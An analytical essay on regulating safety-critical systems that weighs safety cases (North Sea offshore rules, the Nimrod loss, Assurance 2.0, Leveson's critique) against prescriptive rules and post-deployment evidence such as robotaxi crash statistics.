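The third step concerns new technology. Rules describe designs that rule-makers have already seen. When a new kind of design appears, a regulator who has only rules must either forbid it or allow it unexamined, and American federal law has done the second with the driving of robotaxis. A regulator who can require a safety case can ask the developer of any machine, as soon as it appears, to show that it is acceptably safe in the place where it will be used.

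Finally, a safety case connects different kinds of evidence to a single claim. The shuttle's crossings, bench tests and trials could each look impressive in a separate report, but the tree shows a gap wherever a sub-claim has no evidence under it. Barrell had the same aim offshore, where inspectors had tended to examine one piece of hardware or one activity at a time and could miss how they affected each other.

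All of this depends on someone competent reading the argument and being able to reject it. The older rules for chemical plants on land only required companies to submit a report, and some in the industry wanted the same offshore. Barrell replied that it made no sense to demand a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. Judging a safety case is also harder than carrying out an inspection. Allison described the HSE's move from something close to a tick-list to difficult professional judgement as a steep learning curve. The strongest argument for safety cases therefore assumes a well-staffed regulator, and a country that adopts only the document leaves out a major part of the system.

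### Assurance 2.0 and the recording of doubts

The obvious objection is that a developer who has to argue that its system is safe will look for reasons to think so. Critics blame this confirmation bias for some notorious failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, agree that complacency and confirmation bias are the main hazards of the method. Robin Bloomfield was among the first to propose structured safety cases, and John Rushby's criticism of how authorities certify aircraft software is discussed above. Their remedy is a stricter kind of safety case, which they call Assurance 2.0 and first set out in a 2020 manifesto of the same name.

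Assurance 2.0 first limits an argument to five kinds of move. A developer can make a vague claim precise, replace a claim with another that implies it, split a claim into parts, calculate one value from others, or attach evidence. Each move should normally be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be too. The shuttle's tree fails this test because its three sub-claims can all be true while the shuttle blocks an ambulance. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer would have to add and defend a "side-claim" that the three sub-claims cover every way the shuttle can cause harm.

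The second device is the "defeater", a recorded doubt that anyone working on the case can attach to any point in the argument. For the shuttle, an engineer or assessor might write: "A shuttle that stops correctly at the hospital gate may block an ambulance." The developer then has a few options:

- It can refute the doubt with an argument and evidence of its own, for example by showing that ambulances use a different entrance.
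- It can change the system, perhaps by moving the stop away from the gate, and argue the point afresh.
- It can accept the danger as a residual risk, in writing, where the regulator will see it.

Developers must answer every defeater, or doubt about the argument, before a safety case is finished. The answered doubts stay in the file, so a later assessor with the same worry can see how the developer dealt with it. Developers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe, and see whether they can refute it.

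Bloomfield and Rushby treat evidence with similar suspicion. They ask how much a result should raise one's belief in a claim, and whether it would support a rival claim equally well. One common measure is the ratio between two probabilities:

strength of evidence = P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)

The shuttle completed 3,000 staged crossings without a miss. That result is certain if the brakes never fail, and has a probability of about 0.05 if they fail once in 1,000 crossings. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 20, so someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be about 95 per cent sure that the brakes never fail. But if all the dummies were standing adults, the tests would not support a claim that the shuttle stops for people in wheelchairs. The crossings would have gone just as well if that claim were false, so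 the ratio would be 1.

The aim is a case so thorough that its readers cannot conceive of new information that would change their minds. That standard is demanding, but it is limited by what the readers can conceive of. A defeater that nobody thinks of, such as the ambulance, goes unrecorded. Rushby and his colleagues, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), say only that a systematic search for defeaters "may be an effective way" to counteract confirmation bias. The taxonomy tries to make the search less dependent on imagination by sorting the doubts reported in published cases into types that a developer can look for in a new case. Bloomfield and Rushby also want people with independent and differing opinions involved in the process. The method gives an honest developer a better way to question its own case, and gives an assessor a record to inspect.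 But unless an outsider can add doubts, a developer can still record only those it can easily answer.

### The evidence from the North Sea

The fullest evidence in favour is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). It combined two studies by the regulator's own staff with three by researchers at Aberdeen University. The most quoted result comes from thirteen safety cases that contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after the companies' planned improvements. Expected deaths across these installations fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 per cent.

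The figures for those deaths come from the companies' own risk estimates rather than a count, and some of the improvements had not yet been made. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the gain, and the other ten had a combined reduction of about half a death a year. The HSE itself warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, since companies were also responding to the disaster, to other laws and to commercial pressures.

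The surveys have the same difficulty. Managers at 21 companies were overwhelmingly positive, yet only nine companies said that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to Cullen's report. This result is less damaging than it looks, because the report had recommended safety cases and companies could prepare for them before the law required them. Among 1,102 offshore workers, 72 per cent felt more confident that risks were being managed because every installation would need an accepted safety case. More than one in five believed that the HSE wrote the safety cases, so some of that confidence rested on a misunderstanding.

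The records of the regulator's reviews are more persuasive. By the end of March 1995 the HSE had raised 13 issues that a company had to resolve before its case could be accepted, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. In a sample, about 40 per cent of the issues concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. Companies responded with new or modified equipment, more rigorous searches for hazards and better fire protection on escape routes, although nobody can know how many of these changes a good inspector would have obtained under the old system. The HSE suspected that the indirect effect was as large, because companies that expected questions did more thorough work beforehand. Industry spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on the safety case regulations up to the end of 1995, and could put a figure on very little of the benefit.

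Accident records cannot settle the matter either. None of the five studies compared accident rates, and for disasters the comparison would have meant little so soon. If a fire like Piper Alpha's happened by chance once every 30 years on average, an industry that had changed nothing would still have had about a four in five chance of no such fire in the next seven years. Smaller accidents are frequent enough to compare, but the managers could not separate the effect of the new safety systems from everything else that was reducing them.

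Later studies have added little. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work at the University of York, where much of the method was developed, call the evidence base "poor". The main review they found relied on interviews with practitioners and on published literature that contained very little systematic testing. They regard accounts of big projects that succeeded with safety cases as little more than detailed anecdotes. They add that almost no safety method has been properly tested, since no company will develop the same aircraft or reactor twice to compare two ways of assuring it. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in what circumstances. The North Sea evidence gives a partial answer. It supports the claim that companies found and fixed hazards while they wrote safety cases for a regulator who read them closely,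 but it is much weaker evidence on whether detailed rules, enforced with equal determination, would have done worse.

### Why the UN drafters chose arguments over pass marks

The countries that wrote the 2026 rules for driverless vehicles faced a harder version of Cullen's problem. A brake test can specify a speed and a stopping distance, but a driving test can include only the situations its designers thought of, and a manufacturer could tune its software to pass them. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The rules also don't prescribe a technology, so a company can argue for whatever combination of cameras,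 radar and software it has built.

Safety cases also made international agreement easier because they work under both type approval and self-certification. Sidley notes that the framework leaves each country room to fit it into its own law, and the carmakers' international association praised the drafts for bridging the two systems. But this flexibility means that a regulator can examine a safety case closely in one country while no one reads the same document in another. The offshore experience that defenders of safety cases cite comes entirely from a country where the regulator had to read and accept every case.

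## The case against safety cases

Critics of safety cases cite the one for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that Britain's Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. The Ministry of Defence had the safety case drawn up between 2001 and 2005. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case had listed the fire hazard, but nobody had read the document properly.

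### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod aircraft XV230 refuelled from a tanker in mid-air over Helmand. Some of the fuel most probably overflowed, collected in a bay low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot duct. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of a government-commissioned inquiry, traced the danger to three design decisions over twenty years. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted the duct, which carried hot air from one engine to restart another in flight, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers. It connected another unit to the duct in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

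Three organisations had a chance to catch the problem. BAE Systems, which had absorbed the original manufacturer, did the first two phases of the safety case. The MOD team that managed the Nimrod fleet was the customer and did the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose these figures at the handover meetings in 2004. The MOD team had given the project to a relatively junior person and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The MOD team then settled the remaining hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable", a category for risks that would be impracticable or grossly expensive to reduce further.

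Haddon-Cave, by then a High Court judge, gave more details in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the work took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrods' base, RAF Kinloss, took part in it, and very few people there knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

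The Nimrod Review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Those years had included fuel leaks, and in November 2004 the duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and criticised ten individuals. It concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

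### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave then listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many were far too long, sometimes to justify their price, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. MOD teams routinely hired consultants to write them, some of whom had never seen the type of aircraft, while the crews and mechanics who knew it best had little or no say. For old aircraft, the writers relied on design paperwork from decades earlier and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process but paid little attention to whether the conclusions were right. The finished safety cases were then filed away and not used.

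Of the faults the Nimrod Review found in safety cases, the closest to the critics' argument is that they became a self-fulfilling prophecy. Authors set out to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. The review therefore recommended that the MOD rename safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that their purpose is to manage risk. Each aircraft type would have one concise risk case for its whole life, supported by a single risk register. The armed services or their regulator would write it instead of industry, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. The review summarised the other qualities it wanted with the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

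A weakness of the proposal is that if the regulator helps to write the risk case, someone else has to judge it. The term "risk case" also never caught on, even in military aviation. The Military Aviation Authority, the independent regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, still uses "safety case". Its manual on the subject, *MASSC*, adopts the reasoning that Cullen applied to oil platforms and puts the onus on the operator.

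Few of these complaints were new. Lord Cullen heard similar ones about the railways in another inquiry, held after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. An assistant chief inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". In 2008 Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop Goal Structuring Notation, published a list of seven traps. One was the "apologetic" safety case, which explains away a defect because a redesign would cost too much. Another was the illusion of pictures, in which large coloured diagrams, like the yards-long ones Haddon-Cave had seen, inspire confidence whatever the quality of the argument.

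### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the task of arguing that a system is safe, however good the authors are. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues that people given this task are prone to confirmation bias. Even honest people notice results that fit the conclusion, interpret ambiguous ones in its favour and stop looking once they have enough evidence. Leveson's slides from around the same time, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, add that there is "always a way to argue that something is safe".

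Her remedy is to reverse the task, so that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. The difference is easy to see with the shuttle. An engineer who has to show that it stops for pedestrians will stage crossings, and after 3,000 successes will feel entitled to the claim. An engineer who has to find a way for the shuttle to kill someone has no reason to repeat a test that it always passes. That engineer is more likely to stand at the hospital gate and think of ambulances, or ask what the supervisor does when fog halts all four shuttles at once. (Leveson has her own method for such a search, called STPA.)

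*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) goes further and holds that researchers have shown a safety case free of the bias to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. The same could be true of any assessment that developers write about their own product, including a file of test results for a prescriptive standard, so Leveson's argument needs to compare safety cases with other assessments. A participant in the mailing-list debate *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) restated her claim as a comparison, saying that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe if they argue that it is than if they tick off specific precautions. He doubted that confirmation bias was the right name for such an effect. The claim is plausible, but Leveson's slides support it mainly with Nimrod and her own reading of published safety cases, most of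 which she considers incorrect.

Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who helped develop the offshore regime at the HSE and later designed Australia's, replied in detail in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts the point about confirmation bias and says it is why British and Australian regulators challenge every offshore safety case so hard. He complains that Leveson gives the regulator too little attention. He has a stake in the system he defends, but the Nimrod record supports him on this point, since no one seriously challenged BAE Systems' claims.

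Leveson also objects that safety cases take up employees' attention. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little time making the system safe. An independent reader does not solve this problem, and may make it worse by asking for more documentation.

### The case for prescribed requirements

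If safety arguments are so easy to distort, a regulator could go back to telling developers what to do, in more or less detail. Leveson distinguishes rules that specify design features, such as electrical codes, from rules that require a general property, such as that a machine fail into a safe state. Other rules prescribe the developer's process. The American military standard MIL-STD-882 lists tasks, including identifying each hazard and tracking it until it is eliminated or controlled, and leaves the methods to the developer. The customer chooses which tasks apply and approves the plan.

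A prescriptive rule could well have saved XV230. If the MOD had required fire suppression wherever fuel could reach a hot duct, and had applied the rule to aircraft designed in the 1960s, wording alone could not have justified rating the bay "Tolerable". Prescribed requirements are also easier to enforce. Sujan and colleagues found that many industries define poorly what makes a safety case acceptable. Each case brings a different argument and different evidence, so overstretched regulators struggle to build expertise. Sujan and colleagues cite the legal scholar Rena Steinzor, who argued that the American petrochemical industry should not adopt the British system because the American regulator lacked the resources.

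Civil aviation is the critics' best example. Aircraft certification does not require a safety case, and Sujan and colleagues note that the industry's accident rates are extremely low. Leveson cites the US Navy, which tightened its requirements for submarines after the *Thresher* sank in 1963 and has not lost a submarine certified under them since. Wilkinson answers that the Navy runs a few classes of similar submarines, while oil platforms differ in design and belong to many companies. This reply is fair, but it implies that prescriptive requirements can work well for many copies of a few familiar designs.

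Rushby regards the unwritten argument behind a standard as a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Experts on aircraft software could draw on decades of experience when they worked out that argument. Experts on driverless shuttles would have much less experience to draw on, so either they write rules that may miss the main hazards or the developer makes a new argument. The two approaches can be combined, as Cullen's minimum standards for the North Sea show.

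### How confidence shrinks along an argument

Even an honest argument gets weaker as it gets longer. The shuttle's top claim rests on five statements: the three sub-claims about braking, broken parts and bad weather, and the two assumptions about the hazard list and the supervisor. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. Suppose also that the five are independent, meaning that finding out whether one is true would tell the assessor nothing about the others. The confidence that all five are true is

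0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a safety case depends on twenty independent statements and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each, the assessor should be only about 36 per cent confident that all twenty are true. Even with five statements, the assessor would need about 99 per cent confidence in each to be 95 per cent confident in all of them.

The assumption of independence often fails. If all five statements depend on the same test records, and those records are either sound or worthless, the statements either all hold or all fail, and confidence in the whole stays at 95 per cent. Doubts can also be mutually exclusive. A detector may be too insensitive and miss pedestrians, or so sensitive that it halts the shuttle more often than the supervisor can handle, but the same setting is unlikely to have both faults. If no two of the five doubts could come true together,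 their chances would add up to 25 per cent, leaving 75 per cent confidence in the whole. The true figure therefore lies between 75 and 95 per cent, and assuming independence gives a figure near the bottom of that range.

Two pieces of evidence for the same claim support it far less if they share weaknesses. If simulations and track tests each have a 5 per cent chance of misleading the assessor, independently of one another, the chance that both mislead is 1 in 400. But if the same engineers chose the same scenarios for both, that chance could be as high as 5 per cent, in which case the second piece of evidence would add nothing.

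The shuttle may be safe even if one of the statements is false, so the 77 per cent does not imply a 23 per cent chance that it is unsafe. The participant in the mailing-list debate makes the same point about bad arguments in general. The percentages are also judgements that nobody can measure. Still, the calculation shows why the size of a diagram several yards long should not reassure anyone. It does not favour prescriptive standards, because a developer who meets 71 objectives for aircraft software also relies on having met all of them and on the objectives being the right ones, without anyone having to write down how confident they are.

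### Studies of whether safety cases work

Critics and defenders of safety cases have both cited the North Sea's accident record. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the published British data do not support her claim. Zotov (2021) says in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that the North Sea's recurring major accidents stopped after safety cases were introduced. The accident record is too limited to support either Leveson's claim or Zotov's.

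Sujan and colleagues made the broadest comparison. To judge whether hospitals should adopt safety cases, they examined six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. In early 2011, an expert on each industry reviewed its literature using a common template, and two other experts checked the result. People from industry and healthcare then discussed the findings at a workshop. The researchers acknowledge that these rapid reviews may have missed material or introduced bias. The reviews also covered only areas where safety cases already played an important role, so the study could not compare these with similar areas that did not use them.

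They found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted the method because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit. A review of the rules for major chemical hazards on land had found no direct evidence that the rules reduced accident risks. Serious train accidents kept declining after the railways introduced safety cases in 1994, but they had already been declining before then. A study of oil and gas in New Zealand and Australia found that the industry still regarded safety cases as the most effective approach, despite poor implementation. The opinions of people who work with a method are useful evidence, but they cannot show what would have happened under a different one.

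Wilkinson relies on a 2003 literature review of the perceived benefits of safety cases, which the consultancy Vectra wrote for the HSE. The review found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. The evidence on safety culture was mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

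Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, warned that without better evidence the safety case community "risks a crisis of legitimacy". Their paper critically discusses existing research and sets out a plan for more, but has no new data on accidents. They explain that evidence is scarce because few safety cases are public, companies cannot share data, and nobody funds long studies with control groups. Researchers also tend to test the wrong thing. An earlier review had collected seven claims for the method, such as that it organises information better, but these were too broad to study. Habli and colleagues want theories that specify how writing a safety case is supposed to change what engineers do, including some that are unfavourable to the method.

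The three researchers sketch a study comparing developers of aircraft software who use a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the usual file of DO-178C documents. The study would first measure how well each group understood the ways its software could contribute to hazards, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years. The researchers suggest that a safety case might make little difference to a conventional braking system but reduce incidents in an aircraft that taxis by itself, in which case both sides would be partly right. They admit that such a study would be expensive, and doubt that industry would pay for it.

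In healthcare, Sujan and colleagues recommend that hospitals write safety cases to set out their risks, but that regulators not treat them as proof that a service is acceptably safe. This approach is close to Haddon-Cave's risk case, and it does not ask authors to conclude that the service is safe, which Leveson thinks would bias them. However, a regulator deciding whether to allow a new system still needs someone to judge whether it is acceptably safe.

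### Is Nimrod evidence against the method?

Defenders of safety cases say Nimrod shows bad practice. Wilkinson calls it a seriously flawed model of a safety case, and Haddon-Cave told the nuclear engineers that safety cases are "invaluable" if people use them properly.

Much of the record supports them. The people who drew up the hazard list found the fire risk. The failure came afterwards, when nobody assessed it properly or insisted on an answer. Those involved were also working under pressures that would have damaged any method. The Review's chapter on the MOD, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a drive to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20 per cent in five years. In 1998 reviewers warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, and officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". A project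 team under those pressures might have ticked a checklist just as carelessly. Leveson goes too far when she says in her slides that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave saw the Nimrod safety case as the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and thought the people responsible had wasted it.

Blaming bad practice is a weak defence of safety cases because the same bad practice keeps recurring. Cullen heard about it on the railways, Kelly described it in 2008, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors has appendices on common problems with safety cases and on the Nimrod shortcomings. Inge, Gardner and Brooking (2024), writing about British defence, say that safety cases are still "all too often" documents bolted on to an existing product, in many cases by consultants. Richard Hawkins, who works on the method at York,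 reports in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) that there are clear examples of good practice but many more in which people do not use safety cases effectively. If competent organisations in several industries make the same mistakes for a quarter of a century, a regulator should expect them from the next developer too, and some of the blame belongs to the method.

A regulator who asks for a safety case therefore has to plan for a poor one. Prescription may not do better, since nobody has counted how often developers comply with rules just as emptily. Hawkins suggests that developers challenge the argument as they write it. The developer drafts one level, lists the ways it could be wrong and decides how to deal with each before drafting the next. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and the developer updates it as the system changes. Assurance 2.0, which also records doubts,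 has a similar aim. Either method would have required someone to write an answer beside H73, but the MOD team did write one, "Tolerable". Only a reader who knew the aircraft and had the authority to ground it could have rejected that answer.

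## The case for relying on evidence gathered after release

The clearest warnings about the Nimrod's duct came from aircraft in service. A third view of approval is that evidence from use will nearly always be more informative than any file a developer can write beforehand, and that an assessment before release proves very little about how often a complex system will hurt people. Supporters of this view therefore want regulators to let developers deploy carefully, collect the results, order recalls when something goes wrong, and leave the courts to make companies pay for the harm they cause.

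American road vehicle regulation already relies largely on evidence gathered after release. NHTSA (2025) promised "tailored and progressive operational oversight" of driverless vehicles on the road when it announced faster exemptions for them. The carmakers' lobby opposes review before deployment. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, wants officials to judge the cars on consistent data from millions of miles and to discount single viral videos, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. The legal economist Steven Shavell gave the classic argument for liability, which works best when companies know their risks better than officials do. He thought it works badly when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably never face a lawsuit.

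The statistical argument comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe, and concluded that regulation would have to adapt as evidence came in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes how releasing cars early might help them reach the standard of the average driver sooner and save more lives overall, but public anger after an early crash could also halt the whole industry.

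### How many miles it takes

Traffic deaths are rare per mile. The American rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024 and 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Suppose a fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile. The chance that it drives *N* miles without a death is then about e^(−rN). If that chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, and one can reject the rate *r* with 95 per cent confidence. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the highest rate that a clean record leaves open is

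upper bound on *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *N*

A fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a death to show that it is no worse than a human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. RAND used a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need more than eleven years to drive 250 million miles.

Good cars can easily fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22 per cent chance of having none. After one death the fleet needs about 395 million miles to support the same claim, and after two about 525 million. The required mileage also rises as human drivers improve. In the first quarter of 2026 the rate was 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), which would raise the original requirement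 from 250 million to about 300 million miles.

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up quickly. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the city streets where it operates. At that rate, 800,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a car has fewer of them than human drivers do. But a car that rarely has small crashes may still occasionally have a terrible one, so a good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths.

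The earlier calculation for aircraft software led to the same impasse. Kalra and Paddock found that the fleets of 2016 would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles. Waymo's fleet now drives over four million miles a week in commercial service, a pace at which 250 million miles take about 14 months. This makes it possible to gather evidence that was out of reach before release, but only by putting the cars among people who did not volunteer for the test.

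### What the driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. It reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death, or about three of these serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports required by federal law and publishes its mileage, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

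Peer-reviewed work covering fewer miles reached similar results. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, examined 56.7 million miles and found significantly lower rates of injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than among human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues then tested, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, whether robotaxis drive at easier times, and found that the fleet drives disproportionately in dense areas and late at night, when crash rates are highest. After they adjusted for this over 127 million miles, the rate of serious or fatal crashes was 90 per cent lower than among human drivers.

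Waymo employs many of these researchers, so an independent study matters more than its size suggests. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a body funded by American insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas human drivers report about half their crashes. To make the comparison fairer, the three researchers read the account of every driverless crash and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 across 50 million Waymo miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The overall reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers.

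Part of the gap in injuries arises because the Waymo was empty in nearly half of those 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect by comparing types of crash among all American operators. In that comparison, 28 per cent of crashes with driverless cars injured someone, against 66 per cent of those with human drivers. For driverless cars with someone aboard the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82 per cent. The reduction in injuries for people who ride in the cars is probably smaller than the headline figure, but it is hard to attribute entirely to empty cars.

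For deaths, the IIHS data offer a closer comparison than the national rate, which includes rural roads and motorways. Human drivers on the city streets in that study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash up to December 2024. Federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one, according to *Data*, an article on Waymo's record in Phoenix from a Tucson news site. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off.

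With one fatal crash, the 95 per cent upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is below the human figure, and with two, the bound is 2.3, just above that figure. Neither count covers January to May 2025, so a single fatal crash in those months could move the bound from below the human figure to above it. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. The record suggests, but does not yet prove, that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

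The same comparison can't be made for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail. Cruise stopped driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It had 41 of the crashes that the IIHS researchers judged worth reporting, but without its mileage, nobody outside the company could tell whether its crash rate was high or low.

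### Why an approval goes out of date

An approval covers one version of a system in stated operating conditions, but developers change the version often. Waymo tests each new software release against its own criteria, but its crash figures pool every release because splitting them up would leave too few crashes in each group. A release that stays on the road for three months drives about 50 million miles, a fifth of what the calculation for deaths requires. More frequent harms are easier to track. The fleet drives four million miles a week and has two or three injury crashes in that time, so a release that doubled the number would stand out within a month or two. A release that was much worse only in rare, deadly situations could be replaced before anyone noticed the problem.

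Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in cities that Waymo has yet to enter, or for other companies. Their data contain no motorway driving, since the driverless cars did not use motorways in those years, so the data could not show how the cars would handle motorway roadworks. Waymo later began carrying passengers on motorways. In 2026 it suspended that service and recalled thousands of vehicles after cars had driven through construction zones at speed, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

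A system can become less accurate even when its developer hasn't changed it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off software that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients so much that the software raised too many false alarms. Benefits programs can have the same problem when the law or the labour market changes. A developer who monitored only its own updates would miss this drift, because it comes from changes in the inputs.

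### Staged release, change plans and reporting

Staged release limits how many people a bad system can hurt before there is enough evidence to judge it. A developer might start with a few cars in one district by day, then add nights, rain and more districts, expanding only after a clean record at each stage. The aircraft researchers Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini had the same idea, and NHTSA can likewise widen or withdraw Zoox's permission to operate. The formula gives the risk a regulator accepts at each step. A fleet that has driven *N* miles without a death could still have a death rate as high as 3 ÷ *N*, so another *N* miles could cause up to three deaths on average. That figure stays the same each time the total distance doubles, so the regulator needs some other reason to think the true rate is much lower.

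The change plans that developers of medical software can agree with the FDA in advance deal with a narrower problem, the developer's own updates. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise these plans, and the agency's guidance asks developers to assess the benefits and risks of the changes. Under such a plan, the developer of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might propose to retrain it on images from two new makes of scanner, and promise to release the new version only if it finds at least as many strokes as the old one on a test set kept apart from the training data. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without asking again, but the plan would not cover retraining on images from a third make.

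Such a plan is strong because the developer commits to the test before seeing the result. But it covers only changes that the developer foresees and makes, so it would not have helped the hospital with the sepsis alarms. Someone still has to compare the program's warnings with what happens to patients.

In-service reporting is supposed to supply that evidence, and the UN rules on driverless vehicles will require it. Its usefulness depends on what companies must report. In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, but not the miles driven. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says that "the present data collection system isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. IIHS researchers had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and then read them one by one. They want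 companies to report mileage by month and place, and whether a person was supervising.

The companies also write the accounts of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to sort these accounts by seriousness. It rated 46 per cent of the crashes involving police as too minor to report, because the operators' accounts did not mention the police. In 26 crashes, the data on the point of contact indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. Working from the operators' accounts, the model identified this in only seven. The omissions need not be deliberate, but a regulator who relies on these accounts gets the company's version of events.

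### Hazards that appeared only in service

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had not responded to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. He refused to call such scenes rare "edge cases" and described the problem as a "functional insufficiency", the engineering term for an inadequate design that works as intended. The imaginary shuttle that stopped correctly at the hospital gate and held up an ambulance had the same fault.

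Crash statistics miss nearly all harm of this kind. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so if a robotaxi delays an ambulance without a collision and the patient dies, the death does not enter the comparison with human drivers. The 95 per cent reduction and the letter can therefore both be accurate. Anyone who relies on evidence from use has to decide in advance what to count, which requires a list of hazards, the part of the safety case that critics trust least.

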